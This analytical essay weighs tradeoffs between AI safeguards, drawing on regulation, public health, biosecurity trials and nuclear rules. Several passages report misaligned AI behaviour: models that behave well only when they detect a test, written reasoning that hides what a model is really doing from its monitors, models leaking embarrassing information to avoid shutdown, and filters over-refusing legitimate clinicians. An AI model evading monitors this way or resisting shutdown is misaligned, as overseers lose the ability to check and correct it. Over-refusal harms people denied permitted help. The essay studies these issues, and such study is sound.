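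Other safeguards fail only against people with the right access. Researchers have tried to make models with freely downloadable parameters "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite work in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. This is a strong reason not to rely on unlearning alone when anyone can retrain the model, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that users can reach only through a company's website.

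A test may also misrepresent ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, a safeguard against bad behaviour will appear to do nothing in the test, because there is little bad behaviour to prevent. The same problem can make a useless safeguard look effective, if something other than the safeguard makes the model behave well in the test with it and badly in the test without it.

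#### Is the safeguard one of several layers?

AI developers usually combine safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues call this "defence-in-depth" and compare it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They consider every current layer flawed, but think the layers can give much stronger protection together. A layer that looks weak on its own may therefore be worth keeping if it stops attacks that the others let through.

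Layered safeguards also make null results easy to misread. Suppose a company has two filters, and both stop the same 90 attacks out of every 100. Researchers remove filter A and find that 10 attacks still get through, as before. Others remove only filter B and find the same. Both findings are correct, but if the company responds by removing both filters, all 100 attacks get through. Reviewers who approve such findings one at a time need to know which other safeguards were in place during each study, and whether anyone has since proposed removing them.

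A safeguard can also weaken while still doing some good. One example is *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or programs look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reported that this monitoring was weaker for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and responded by adding other checks. If the written reasoning leaves out what a model is really doing, reading more of it won't help much, but a different kind of check might. If the new checks also depend on the written reasoning, they may fail in the same cases, so a reviewer would want to see them tested on examples that the monitoring missed.

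## Proposals to move effort from one hazard to another

When a hazard turns out to be smaller than people thought, somebody usually proposes spending less effort on it and more on another. If the total effort is fixed, this is a mixed change, because every hour added to one hazard is taken from the other. The wording of the proposal hides this, because "review fewer biology results" sounds like relaxing precautions and "review more cyber results" sounds like tightening them, even when both describe the same transfer of hours. The change tightens precautions overall only if the hours taken away were doing no good, or if the organisation adds new hours and leaves the old ones where they are.

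### The last hour spent on each hazard

Suppose a company has 100 hours of expert review a month to divide between two hazards. If it spends h1 hours on the first and h2 on the second, the expected harms are

60·e^(−h1/50) and 40·e^(−h2/50).

Without any review, the hazards would cause 60 and 40 units of harm. Each extra hour removes about 2 percent of whatever harm remains.

Total harm is lowest when the last hour spent on each hazard averts the same amount of harm. If the last hour on the second hazard averted more, the company could gain by moving an hour there from the first, and it should keep moving hours until the two were equal. In this example, that means

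(60/50)·e^(−h1/50) = (40/50)·e^(−h2/50).

Since h1 + h2 = 100, the solution is h1 = 50 + 25·ln(60/40), or about 60 hours on the first hazard and 40 on the second. Each hazard then causes 18.0 units of harm, and the last hour spent on each prevents about 0.36 units.

Suppose an AI agent reports that the first hazard would cause only 20 units without review. If the agent is right, the last hour spent on that hazard averts only 0.12 units, and the best split becomes about 33 hours on the first hazard and 67 on the second.

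| | First hazard | Second hazard | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding true, hours stay at 60 and 40 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| Finding true, hours move to 33 and 67 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| Finding false, hours stay at 60 and 40 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Finding false, hours move to 33 and 67 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 41.6 |

Moving the hours saves 3.22 units if the finding is true and loses 5.58 if it is false. The move is therefore worthwhile on average only if the probability that the finding is true is at least 5.58 / (3.22 + 5.58), or about 63 percent. This threshold is above one half because review is most valuable where the hazard is large, and the first hazard is large exactly when the finding is false.

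The company could also move fewer hours. If the finding is 50 percent likely to be true, the first hazard's average size is 40, the same as the second's, so it is best to split the hours 50-50. Expected harm is then 29.4, compared with 30.0 if the company moves no hours and 31.2 if it moves all 27. Checking the finding first might be better still.

Organisations sometimes cut effort on one hazard without adding it to the other. If the 27 hours go to other work instead, total harm rises from 24.0 to 28.4 even if the finding is true, and from 36.0 to 49.2 if it is false. The change then relaxes precautions, so a reviewer should ask where the hours will go and who has agreed to use them.

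### Tengs and Graham on haphazard spending

The best-known attempt to measure the loss from dividing effort badly between hazards comes from public health. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected economic analyses of American measures that lower the chance of an early death, and calculated the cost of each per year of life saved. Some of the 587 measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save about 147 years through medicine.

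In a 1996 book chapter, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that a better allocation could save about 60,000 more American lives a year. One of Graham's co-workers gave examples in a paper for the NCPA, a think tank. Heart transplants cost about $253 million a year and added about 1,600 years of life, or $158,000 for each year. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life. The example of seat belts in school buses contains an error. According to the paper, putting them in 3 percent of buses costs $1.6 million a year, saves one child's life a year and costs $2.8 million per year of life saved. But a rescued child would normally live for decades, so the cost would be tens of thousands of dollars per year of life. The $2.8 million figure can be right only if the belts save far less than one child a year.

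In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, which borrows the 1995 paper's title, Heinzerling accused Graham of encouraging people to misread the 60,000 figure. The figure is the number of lives that different spending could save, but readers took it to mean that federal regulations kill 60,000 Americans a year, which Graham called "statistical murder". She also objected that the research relies on controversial moral judgments about whose life is worth saving. For instance, counting years of life gives a child's death more weight than a pensioner's.

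The data are also a poor guide to moving money. The 1995 paper counted any strategy that lowers the chance of early death, so its list can include proposals that nobody adopted, and dropping one of those frees no money. Its figures are averages for whole measures, but the allocation rule depends on the effect of the last dollar spent. A vaccination programme that already reaches every child may have an excellent average, yet another dollar would add nothing. And if a regulator let a factory drop an expensive pollution control, the savings would go to the factory's owners and customers, not to a hospital, so this would be another case of cutting one precaution without adding to another.

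Large differences in cost-effectiveness are still plausible. Even if a gap of 147 to 1 were wrong by a factor of ten, it would still suggest that some spending should move. The figure of 60,000 lives is much less certain, because it depends on how much of the money could move and how far the cheapest measures could expand.

### Deaths from the cost of safety

A stronger claim is that expensive safeguards themselves cause deaths. The cost of complying with a regulation raises prices or lowers wages. People then have less to spend on medical care and on safer homes and cars, so some of them die sooner. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney in 1990, and the economists Randall Lutter and John Morrall in 1994, estimated that very roughly $10 million in lost income leads to one extra death.

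Later estimates are about ten times higher than Keeney's. Broughel and Viscusi (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, put the figure for 2019 between $83.1 million and $133.8 million, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. A summary by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, gives their earlier estimate as $99.3 million. American consumer prices about doubled between 1990 and 2019, so inflation explains little of the increase.

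Suppose that people cut their health spending by 10 cents for every dollar of income they lose, and that each $10 million cut from health spending leads to one death. A $100 million loss of income then causes one death. If people cut health spending by 20 cents instead, a $50 million loss is enough. The estimated income loss per death is therefore very sensitive to how people adjust their budgets.

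With the higher estimate, many regulations that seemed to cause more deaths than they prevent would instead save lives on balance. A rule that costs $50 million for each life it saves would cause five deaths per life saved if $10 million of lost income causes a death, but only about 0.46 if the figure is $108.5 million. The rule would still cost far more than the $9 million at which the government values preventing a death. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore reject most such rules at costs far below the level at which they would cause more deaths than they prevent.

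The infant-seat rule fails even the later test. Newman and colleagues put its cost at $1.3 billion in fares per death prevented. At that cost, lost income would cause about 12 deaths for each one the rule prevented, before any adjustment for inflation.

The first objection to this kind of reasoning is that the calculation treats the fares as money that vanishes. Parents lose the fare, but airlines, their staff and their shareholders gain some of it. Filters and inspections likewise provide incomes for the people who make and perform them. Society's loss is the value of whatever those people would otherwise have produced, and the health effect depends on who ends up poorer. A loss to wealthy shareholders probably causes fewer deaths than the same loss to poor families.

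Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Poorer people die younger partly because illness prevents them from working, and partly because other things, such as little schooling, lower both income and health. The economist Christopher Ruhm found that American death rates tended to fall during recessions, which counts against the theory that lost income causes deaths, although a short recession may have different effects from a permanent loss of income. A fair analysis would also count the income that a safeguard protects, since people who avoid injury can keep working. In a working paper on nine air pollution rules and other cases, Broughel and Viscusi called the mortality test an important and underused tool. The test seems most useful for extremely expensive rules, where even a large error in the estimate would not change the conclusion.

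### Does work on alignment increase misuse?

In the 100-hour example, work on one hazard hinders work on the other only by using up time. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that success against one hazard from artificial general intelligence (AGI) can directly make another worse. By AGI they mean future AI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. An AI system is *aligned*, roughly, if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

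Better alignment would lower the risk of a takeover by AI but raise the risk of a takeover by people using AI. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI might take control away from people to pursue its own goals. The people who control an AGI might also use it to dominate everybody else, but they could do this only if it followed their wishes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this tradeoff follows from the meaning of alignment. An AI system can be aligned with one person, one company or everyone whose interests matter morally. In the last case, nobody's interests are left out, at least in principle. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough to serve a dictator. The reverse could also happen. Whether the tradeoff exists therefore depends on which techniques people use and who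 can use them.

Their evidence comes from current methods. Training a model on human ratings makes it more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone seeking dangerous information. Harmlessness training works against this, but users can often get around it, and anyone able to train the model further can easily undo it. *Representation engineering*, which changes a model's internal activity directly, can make a model more or less honest. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could use alignment methods to control information, claims that some already use them for censorship and manipulation. It still calls alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm.

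The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum should have compared the world with a given alignment method to the world without it. Yum instead listed good and bad results of aligned AI, including cancer detection and surveillance, but many of them would happen even if nobody solved alignment. Yum also left a misalignment catastrophe off his list of possible harms, although preventing one is the main reason to work on alignment.

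Kirk-Giannini's point fits the allocation rule. If the last hour of alignment work averts 0.36 units of harm from misalignment but adds 0.10 units of harm from misuse, its net benefit is 0.26 units. If the last hour of misuse prevention averts 0.36 units, some hours should move from alignment to misuse prevention. But alignment work would be harmful overall only if it added more harm than it averted, and nobody has measured either amount for AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse.

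Some evidence also suggests that one method can reduce both hazards. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on invented stories and conversations that followed a written set of principles. The training included no harmful requests. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the add-ons cut the success rate of jailbreaks spread over several messages by about 30 percentage points. They also almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information to reach its goals or avoid shutdown. However, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, and the model got worse at coding and using software tools.

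Lowet and Kurzeja tested misuse by users, on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their result does not address misuse by whoever controls the model, since a government could write its own principles and train the model on those. The tradeoff argument is most convincing for that kind of misuse, because a would-be dictator needs reliable control over the model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest measures that could lower both risks, including less competition to build AGI first, outside assessments before release, and legal liability for harm. If these work, they are risk-superior options, but they still take time away from other work.

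### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Research on whether AI helps people make biological weapons can move effort toward this hazard or away from it. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that such results influenced AI companies' decisions to add safeguards. However, these tests measure how well a model answers questions, which is different from doing laboratory work.

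*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Of those 77, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the other 76 (6.6 percent).

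Too few people finished the trial to show whether AI helps novices make viruses. The result is therefore a weak basis for moving reviewers from biology to another hazard. The ratio of the success rates with and without AI was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

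Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gave an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The results suggest a modest benefit, but they are also consistent with no benefit or a large one.

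To see what that means for review hours, suppose the company in the example valued its first hazard, biology, at 60 because it believed AI doubles a novice's chance of success. Suppose also that the harm is proportional to the extra successes.

| True effect of AI on success | Size of the hazard | Best hours on biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0 | 0 |
| 1.42 times | 25 | 38 |
| 2 times (the company's belief) | 60 | 60 |
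| 2.62 times | 97 | 72 |

The central estimate is a move of about 22 hours away from biology, but the interval runs from moving all 60 away to adding 12. These figures reflect only the uncertainty about novices' success at a typical task, which falls far short of carrying out an actual attack.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold increase in success. If the relationship is linear, a 1.42-fold increase would raise the likelihood by about 10 percent and a 2.62-fold increase by about 40 percent. The linear relationship is only an illustration, and the prediction is a judgement about an event with very little data.

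The trial's other limits could make it overstate or understate the risk from AI help. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would stop many real novices, and the researchers had turned off the safety filters that ordinary users face. But newer models may give better advice, and people more skilled at biology or at using AI may benefit more. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on its advisory board. A finding of little benefit would suit AI companies, but the team registered its main comparison beforehand, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

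A computer-based study from the same month points the other way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems with several AI models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reports that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The novices beat experts on several tests but often did worse than the AI models working alone. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

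A company might spend fewer hours on biology if it read only the laboratory trial, and more if it read only the computer study. The laboratory trial matters more if a lack of practical skill stops most would-be attackers. The computer study matters more for people who have that skill but need help with design. Neither study tested such people in a laboratory.

Money is moving towards biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026 with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the money is new to safety work and the lab reduces misuse, this could be a tightening change. If the money comes out of work on other hazards, the change is mixed.

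### Who bears the risk that rises

If a company moves review hours from biology to computer security, its customers may benefit from fewer break-ins, but if it underestimated the biology hazard, the victims of an outbreak could include people who have never used AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar split between those who benefit and those at risk in AI alignment, where the people whose goals an AGI does not serve are the most exposed to misuse. They add that in practice anyone could be at risk, because somebody else may retrain the system.

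A company can normally correct a mistaken shift of effort by moving the hours back next month, but that would not undo an epidemic the shift had allowed. Who bears the risk should be enough to stop a shift when the possible harm is severe and permanent, the evidence does not rule it out, and the people exposed to it have not agreed and gain little in return. A larger expected reduction in harm to other people does not justify the shift in that case, even for someone who usually adds up harms to different people. This objection does not apply if the same people face both risks and would choose the shift themselves.

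A reviewer can apply the test by setting a ceiling on the harm those people may face if the finding is false. If the ceiling for the first hazard is 25 units, the company must keep at least 50·ln(60/25), or about 44 hours, on that hazard, so it can move 16 hours instead of 27. If the finding is true, total harm falls from 24.0 to 21.3, which is most of the gain from the full move. If the finding is false, total harm rises from 36.0 to 38.0, instead of to 41.6 with the full move.

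## Whether a fall in one risk may offset a rise in another

Before asking whether a fall in one risk may offset a rise in another, a reviewer should look for a risk-superior option, which lowers both risks, as the smart airbag does. If such an option is available at a reasonable cost, nobody has to decide whose harm matters more.

### Searching for an option that lowers both risks

When one part of a safeguard provides the protection and another causes the side harm, it may be possible to remove the harm and keep the protection. For example, letting infants use empty airline seats would protect them without the fare that leads families to drive. CrossRiskEval's repair method applies the same idea inside a model by freezing a few neurons during training.

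Existing harms continue during the search for better options. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, suggests that an agency deciding how far to investigate a side risk should weigh the delay and expense against the chance of finding something that leads to a better decision. The same test works for a search for better options. In the filter example, exempting verified users lowers total harm from 9 units a year to 7.5. If the exemption takes six months to build, the delay results in 0.75 units of harm that an immediate exemption would have prevented. Narrowing the filter in the meantime would reduce total harm by 0.25 units over those six months. But narrowing lets misuse harm rise from 6 units a year to 7 in order to help clinicians, so the company still has to decide whether it may make that trade, even for six months.

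### When advice for defenders also helps attackers

Sometimes no risk-superior option exists. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind about AI advice that anyone can read. They start with an everyday example in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user plan how to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the target and asked what tactics to expect, the model listed them, and a bully could use the same list.

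Their mathematical model has a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. The adviser can calculate anything, but the two players may be unable to work out their best plans alone. Mattsson and colleagues prove that these three statements cannot all be true:

- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best plan.
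- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
- Both players get the same advice, with everything they need to understand it.

The proof depends on a link between the two plans, which a small example can show. Suppose the defender can guard one of two sites, worth 3 and 1, and loses the value of a site if the attacker hits it unguarded. Her best plan is to guard the larger site three-quarters of the time, because an attack on either site then costs her 0.75 on average. The attacker's best plan is to hit the larger site with a probability q that makes her do equally badly whichever site she guards:

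3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4.

When there are thousands of possible moves, finding either plan from scratch may be very slow. But someone who knows the defender's plan can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier. The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve such equations and do any calculation the defender can, so advice that is good enough for the defender is also good enough for the attacker.

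Public advice can still leave the defender better off. If both players in the example chose at random, she would lose 1.0 on average, compared with 0.75 when both follow their best plans. In any zero-sum game, her best plan limits her average loss whatever the attacker knows, so his better information hurts her only by helping him avoid mistakes she might have profited from. It can do much more harm to people who never saw the advice or didn't follow it.

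Mattsson and colleagues also show that any two of the theorem's three statements can hold together, as long as the attacker can't find his best plan unaided. For example, an adviser that can tell the players apart could help only the defender. Exempting verified users relies on this idea, although an attacker may pretend to be a defender if the advice is valuable enough.

Withholding some facts can work too. In another of their examples, there are four equally likely situations, and neither player knows which one they are in. The defender's choice alone decides the result in two of them, and the attacker's choice decides it in the other two. If the adviser announces the situation only when the defender's choice decides the result, the defender's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the adviser announces every situation, it stays at 1/2. For the biology filter, a similar policy would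 be to explain how to recognise and treat an infection but not how to grow the organism.

Private advice can leave its recipient worse off when the game is not zero-sum. In one example, a defender with no adviser avoids a risky guess and gets a payoff of 3. With a private adviser she guesses correctly, but the attacker foresees this and changes his move, which leaves her with 2. So even an exemption for verified users needs a check on how attackers respond.

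To claim that no risk-superior option exists for a real safeguard, a company would have to show that attackers and defenders need the same information, that it can't tell them apart, and that no partial answer would help one group more than the other. The theorem assumes the first two conditions, so it isn't evidence for them.

### Sunstein's case for judging net risk

If every available option raises some risk, the obvious approach is to choose the one with the smallest total harm. Sunstein argues that government agencies should do this far more often. He thinks they neglect it partly because they lack information but mainly because they focus on one part of a larger problem. He would let agencies count the risks their rules create unless Congress has clearly forbidden it, and he wants courts to closely review any agency that refuses.

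One of Sunstein's models is a court decision on asbestos, which held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider whether substitutes would be even more dangerous. Car brakes were a particular worry, because asbestos seemed to be the best material for them. For products with no existing substitute, the agency argued that a ban would force industry to invent one. Sunstein thinks this argument may be reasonable, in which case the government could ban asbestos now and assess the substitutes later.

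He also proposed a new law requiring agencies to ensure, as far as feasible, that their rules do not create countervailing risks greater than "those of the regulated risk". Read literally, this would allow a rule that does more harm than good. The biology filter lowers misuse harm from 10 to 6. If it also caused 9 units of harm to clinicians, it would still pass, because 9 is less than 10. The side harm should be compared with the 4 units that the filter removes, which is presumably what he meant.

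Sunstein thinks that comparing risks takes more than counting deaths. He suggests that a rule that saves thirteen children may be worthwhile even if it endangers fifteen elderly people, and he would count years of healthy life instead of lives. He also thinks people can reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary, fairly shared, especially dreaded or potentially catastrophic. He advises starting from the experts' totals and then adjusting them for such concerns.

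#### Does the precautionary principle forbid everything?

The main alternative to adding up risks is the *precautionary principle*. In its strong form, it requires regulation whenever an activity might seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Removing the biology filter might help a poisoner, and keeping it might stop a doctor from recognising a dangerous infection, so the principle forbids both. He thought people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

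The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. He borrowed three conditions from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the extra gains they might give up by being cautious, and the options they reject could have unacceptable results. If all three hold, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner also counts only realistic threats, so a far-fetched disaster does not trigger the principle.

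These limits answer the objection that the principle forbids everything, but they also narrow its use. If removing the filter could realistically lead to an epidemic and keeping it could not, Gardiner's principle may favour keeping it. If keeping it could also let an epidemic spread unnoticed, both options have an unacceptable worst outcome and the principle does not clearly favour either. People also need some idea of probability to decide which threats are realistic, even though the principle is meant for cases without reliable probabilities.

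Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), relied on proportionality instead. He requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, he prefers the less costly ones. A version that demands action against any plausible serious harm can't justify the filter, because it supports the filter on account of misuse and opposes it on account of the harm to clinicians.

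Steel would then adjust how much evidence the principle requires, or how severe the harm must be, until it gives consistent advice. But the two adjustments can lead to opposite results. A principle that requires observed harm may cover the refused clinicians but not a biological attack that has never happened, while one that requires a possible catastrophe may cover the attack but not the clinicians. Anyone applying the principle therefore still has to justify their choice of threshold.

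Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody knows, so he and his critics disagree less than the original charge suggests. All three would give special weight to a possible catastrophe on one side of a decision, but none offers a simple rule for a mixed change when catastrophe is possible on both sides.

### Reasons not to simply add risks

A net total doesn't show who is harmed. A patient who takes aspirin for a headache accepts a risk to her own stomach and gets the benefit herself. But if a company narrows its biology filter, clinicians and their patients gain 1.5 units while victims of misuse lose 1, and the victims get none of the gain. Rawls objected to adding up welfare across a society because it ignores the separateness of persons. Sunstein quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who likewise rejected a view that "matches death for death" regardless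 of how the deaths come about.

But keeping the filter also harms people who get nothing in return, such as a patient whose doctor's request it blocks. A rule against ever harming one person to help another would forbid both keeping the filter and narrowing it. The objection is more useful as a reason to look at how the harm is distributed. A thousand short delays may deserve less weight than one death, even if they add up to the same amount of harm.

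Averages also don't distinguish frequent small harms from rare catastrophes. Suppose one hazard kills 10 people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both kill 10 people a year on average. After 30 years, the frequent hazard has killed 300 people. The rare one has probably killed nobody, but there is about a 3 percent chance that it has killed 10,000 or more. A society may never recover from a large enough disaster, while it can usually learn from frequent small ones and correct its mistakes.

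An error in the estimate for the rare hazard is also much harder to notice. If the true annual chance were 1 in 100, the hazard would kill an average of 100 people a year, but there would still be a 74 percent chance of seeing no disaster in 30 years. A company that offset this hazard against the frequent one could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades without finding out.

This is one case of a wider problem, which is that people often know much more about one side of a tradeoff than the other. Suppose a change will certainly lower one risk by 2.5 units, but has a 90 percent chance of raising another by 1 unit and a 10 percent chance of raising it by 21. The most likely result is that total risk falls by 1.5 units. On average, however, the second risk rises by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 units, so total risk rises by 0.5. If the chance of the larger rise is 5 percent, the average rise is only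 2 units and the change is worthwhile. The change lowers total risk on average only if that chance is below 7.5 percent, and people will often have no good way to tell whether it is.

Using averages instead of most likely values fixes part of the problem, but a thorough search for offsets can create a new one. Suppose an AI agent tests 20 offsets that have no real effect, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.5 units. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will appear to lower risk by about 0.9 units. If the company uses that figure to justify a rise of 0.8 units elsewhere, total risk goes up. Measuring the chosen offset again would usually expose the mistake.

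Consent also matters. People accept risks from surgery or mountaineering that they would resent if somebody else imposed them. A company can ask clinicians whether they would accept an identity check in return for fewer refusals, but it can't ask everyone who might suffer in a biological attack. Patients didn't agree to the filter either. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to choose the smaller imposition, or to let a public body decide, more than a reason to keep the existing safeguard.

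Adding gains and losses together is most defensible when the harms are frequent, recoverable and about equally well measured. It is least defensible when a well-measured convenience for some people is used to justify a poorly understood chance of catastrophe for others. In that case, the company needs a limit on the rising risk that applies however large the gains elsewhere are, like the ceiling in the review-hours example.

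### How two nuclear rules treat mixed changes

In American nuclear regulation, whether a fall in one risk may offset a rise in another has long depended on who is deciding. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the owner of a nuclear power plant make some changes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, set out the steps in a guideline that NRC has endorsed. The details here come from the guideline's final draft, *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000).

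The owner begins by screening the change for bad effects on a "design function", meaning a job that the plant's safety analysis relies on. If there are none, as when the owner replaces a drain valve with a type that leaks less, the change needs no further evaluation under the rule. A single bad effect is enough to require an evaluation, even if the change also has good effects. Owners must screen changes that add equipment as well as those that remove it.

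If the change needs an evaluation, the owner checks it against eight criteria. These include whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the radiation dose people would receive from one. If the change fails any of them, the owner needs NRC's approval. NEI instructs owners to judge each criterion separately, so reducing an accident's consequences cannot offset an increase in its frequency.

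Suppose a change raises the frequency of an accident from 10 to 12 per million years of operation but halves the dose from 20 to 10 units. Frequency multiplied by dose falls 40 percent, from 200 to 120. The owner must still ask for approval, because the draft guideline generally treats a calculated rise of more than 10 percent in accident frequency as more than minimal.

The rule allows such a change, but the owner can't decide alone that the trade is worthwhile. NEI reports that under an earlier version of the rule, getting approval was so burdensome that owners withdrew some beneficial changes. The revised version allows minimal increases without approval. Owners can also evaluate interdependent changes together, such as a new pump and the extra cooling it needs, but they must evaluate unrelated changes separately, so they can't use an unrelated improvement to justify a harmful change.

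#### Offsets that the regulator can accept

An owner who does need approval can propose a package of changes in which some raise risk and others lower it. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, calls this a combined change request. NRC looks at the package's net effect on the frequency of reactor core damage and the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The table gives the limits per million years of operating one reactor.

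| Net rise in core damage | Net rise in large early releases | NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers the request without requiring the plant's total risk |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 for core damage and 10 for releases |
| Above 10 | Above 1 | Would not normally consider it |

Suppose an owner wants more time to repair a pump while the reactor runs, which would raise the frequency of core damage by 12 per million years. NRC would not normally consider this change alone. If the owner also installs a backup power supply that lowers the frequency by 9, the net rise is 3, and NRC could consider the package if the plant's total frequency is below 100 per million years. The package would also have to meet the limits for large early releases. NRC treats all these numbers as approximate.

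Even when the combined change in risk is acceptable, the owner must calculate the effect of each change separately and address its uncertainty. The package should not add to the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, turn minor ones into significant ones, or create significant new ones. It must also preserve the plant's safety margins and its layers of protection.

NRC also rules out trading a higher risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. If the pump change raised the risk from tube ruptures and the backup supply helped only in earthquakes, the package would fail this test even though the net rise would still be 3. One possible reason for the rule is that operating experience gives a better check on estimates for common events, so the trade would accept a fairly well-known harm in return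 for a doubtful benefit.

NRC expects the decision to account for the cumulative effect of changes over time. Otherwise an owner could submit ten packages that each raised core damage by 0.9, all in the lowest band, and add 9 in total.

So an owner cannot approve its own offset between criteria, but the regulator can accept one within limits. AI companies could copy this division of authority more easily than the numbers. Both nuclear procedures deal with radiation accidents, which can be measured in the same units, and neither provides a way to compare a biological attack with an AI's refusal to help a clinician.

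Some newer reactors may use a different procedure. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), the June notice that issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, accepts an industry method as an alternative to the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59. The method applies to certain reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water and whose licences rely more heavily on calculated risk. Their owners must request an exemption from the usual rule. According to the 2025 draft of the same title, the alternative builds on NEI's older guideline. The new guide does not change the offsetting rules for existing water-cooled plants.

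### Offsets that depend on what rivals do

AI companies sometimes defend a weaker precaution by pointing to their competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

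The safety argument for Anthropic continuing development without adequate safeguards is an offset claim. Continuing raises the risk from Anthropic's own models, so the argument must be that pausing would raise the risk from other companies' models by more, because less careful developers would take over the work.

Suppose a pause removes 4 units of risk from the company's own models, a share s of the work moves to rivals, and the rivals create k times as much risk for the same work. The pause then adds 4sk units elsewhere, so it raises total risk only if s × k is greater than 1. If half the work moves, the rivals must create more than twice as much risk for the same work. The threshold is higher if the pause also persuades rivals to slow down a little. For example, if they were creating 12 units of risk and cut that by a tenth, total risk would rise only if s × k were greater than 1.3.

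To support its claim, Anthropic would need evidence about where customers, researchers and investment go when a leading company pauses. It would also need a comparison of its safeguards with its rivals', preferably done by outsiders, because every company has a reason to think it is the careful one. It would need to estimate whether a pause makes rivals speed up, carry on as before or slow down. Evidence that Anthropic would lose its position is not enough, since a company can lose customers without anyone becoming less safe.

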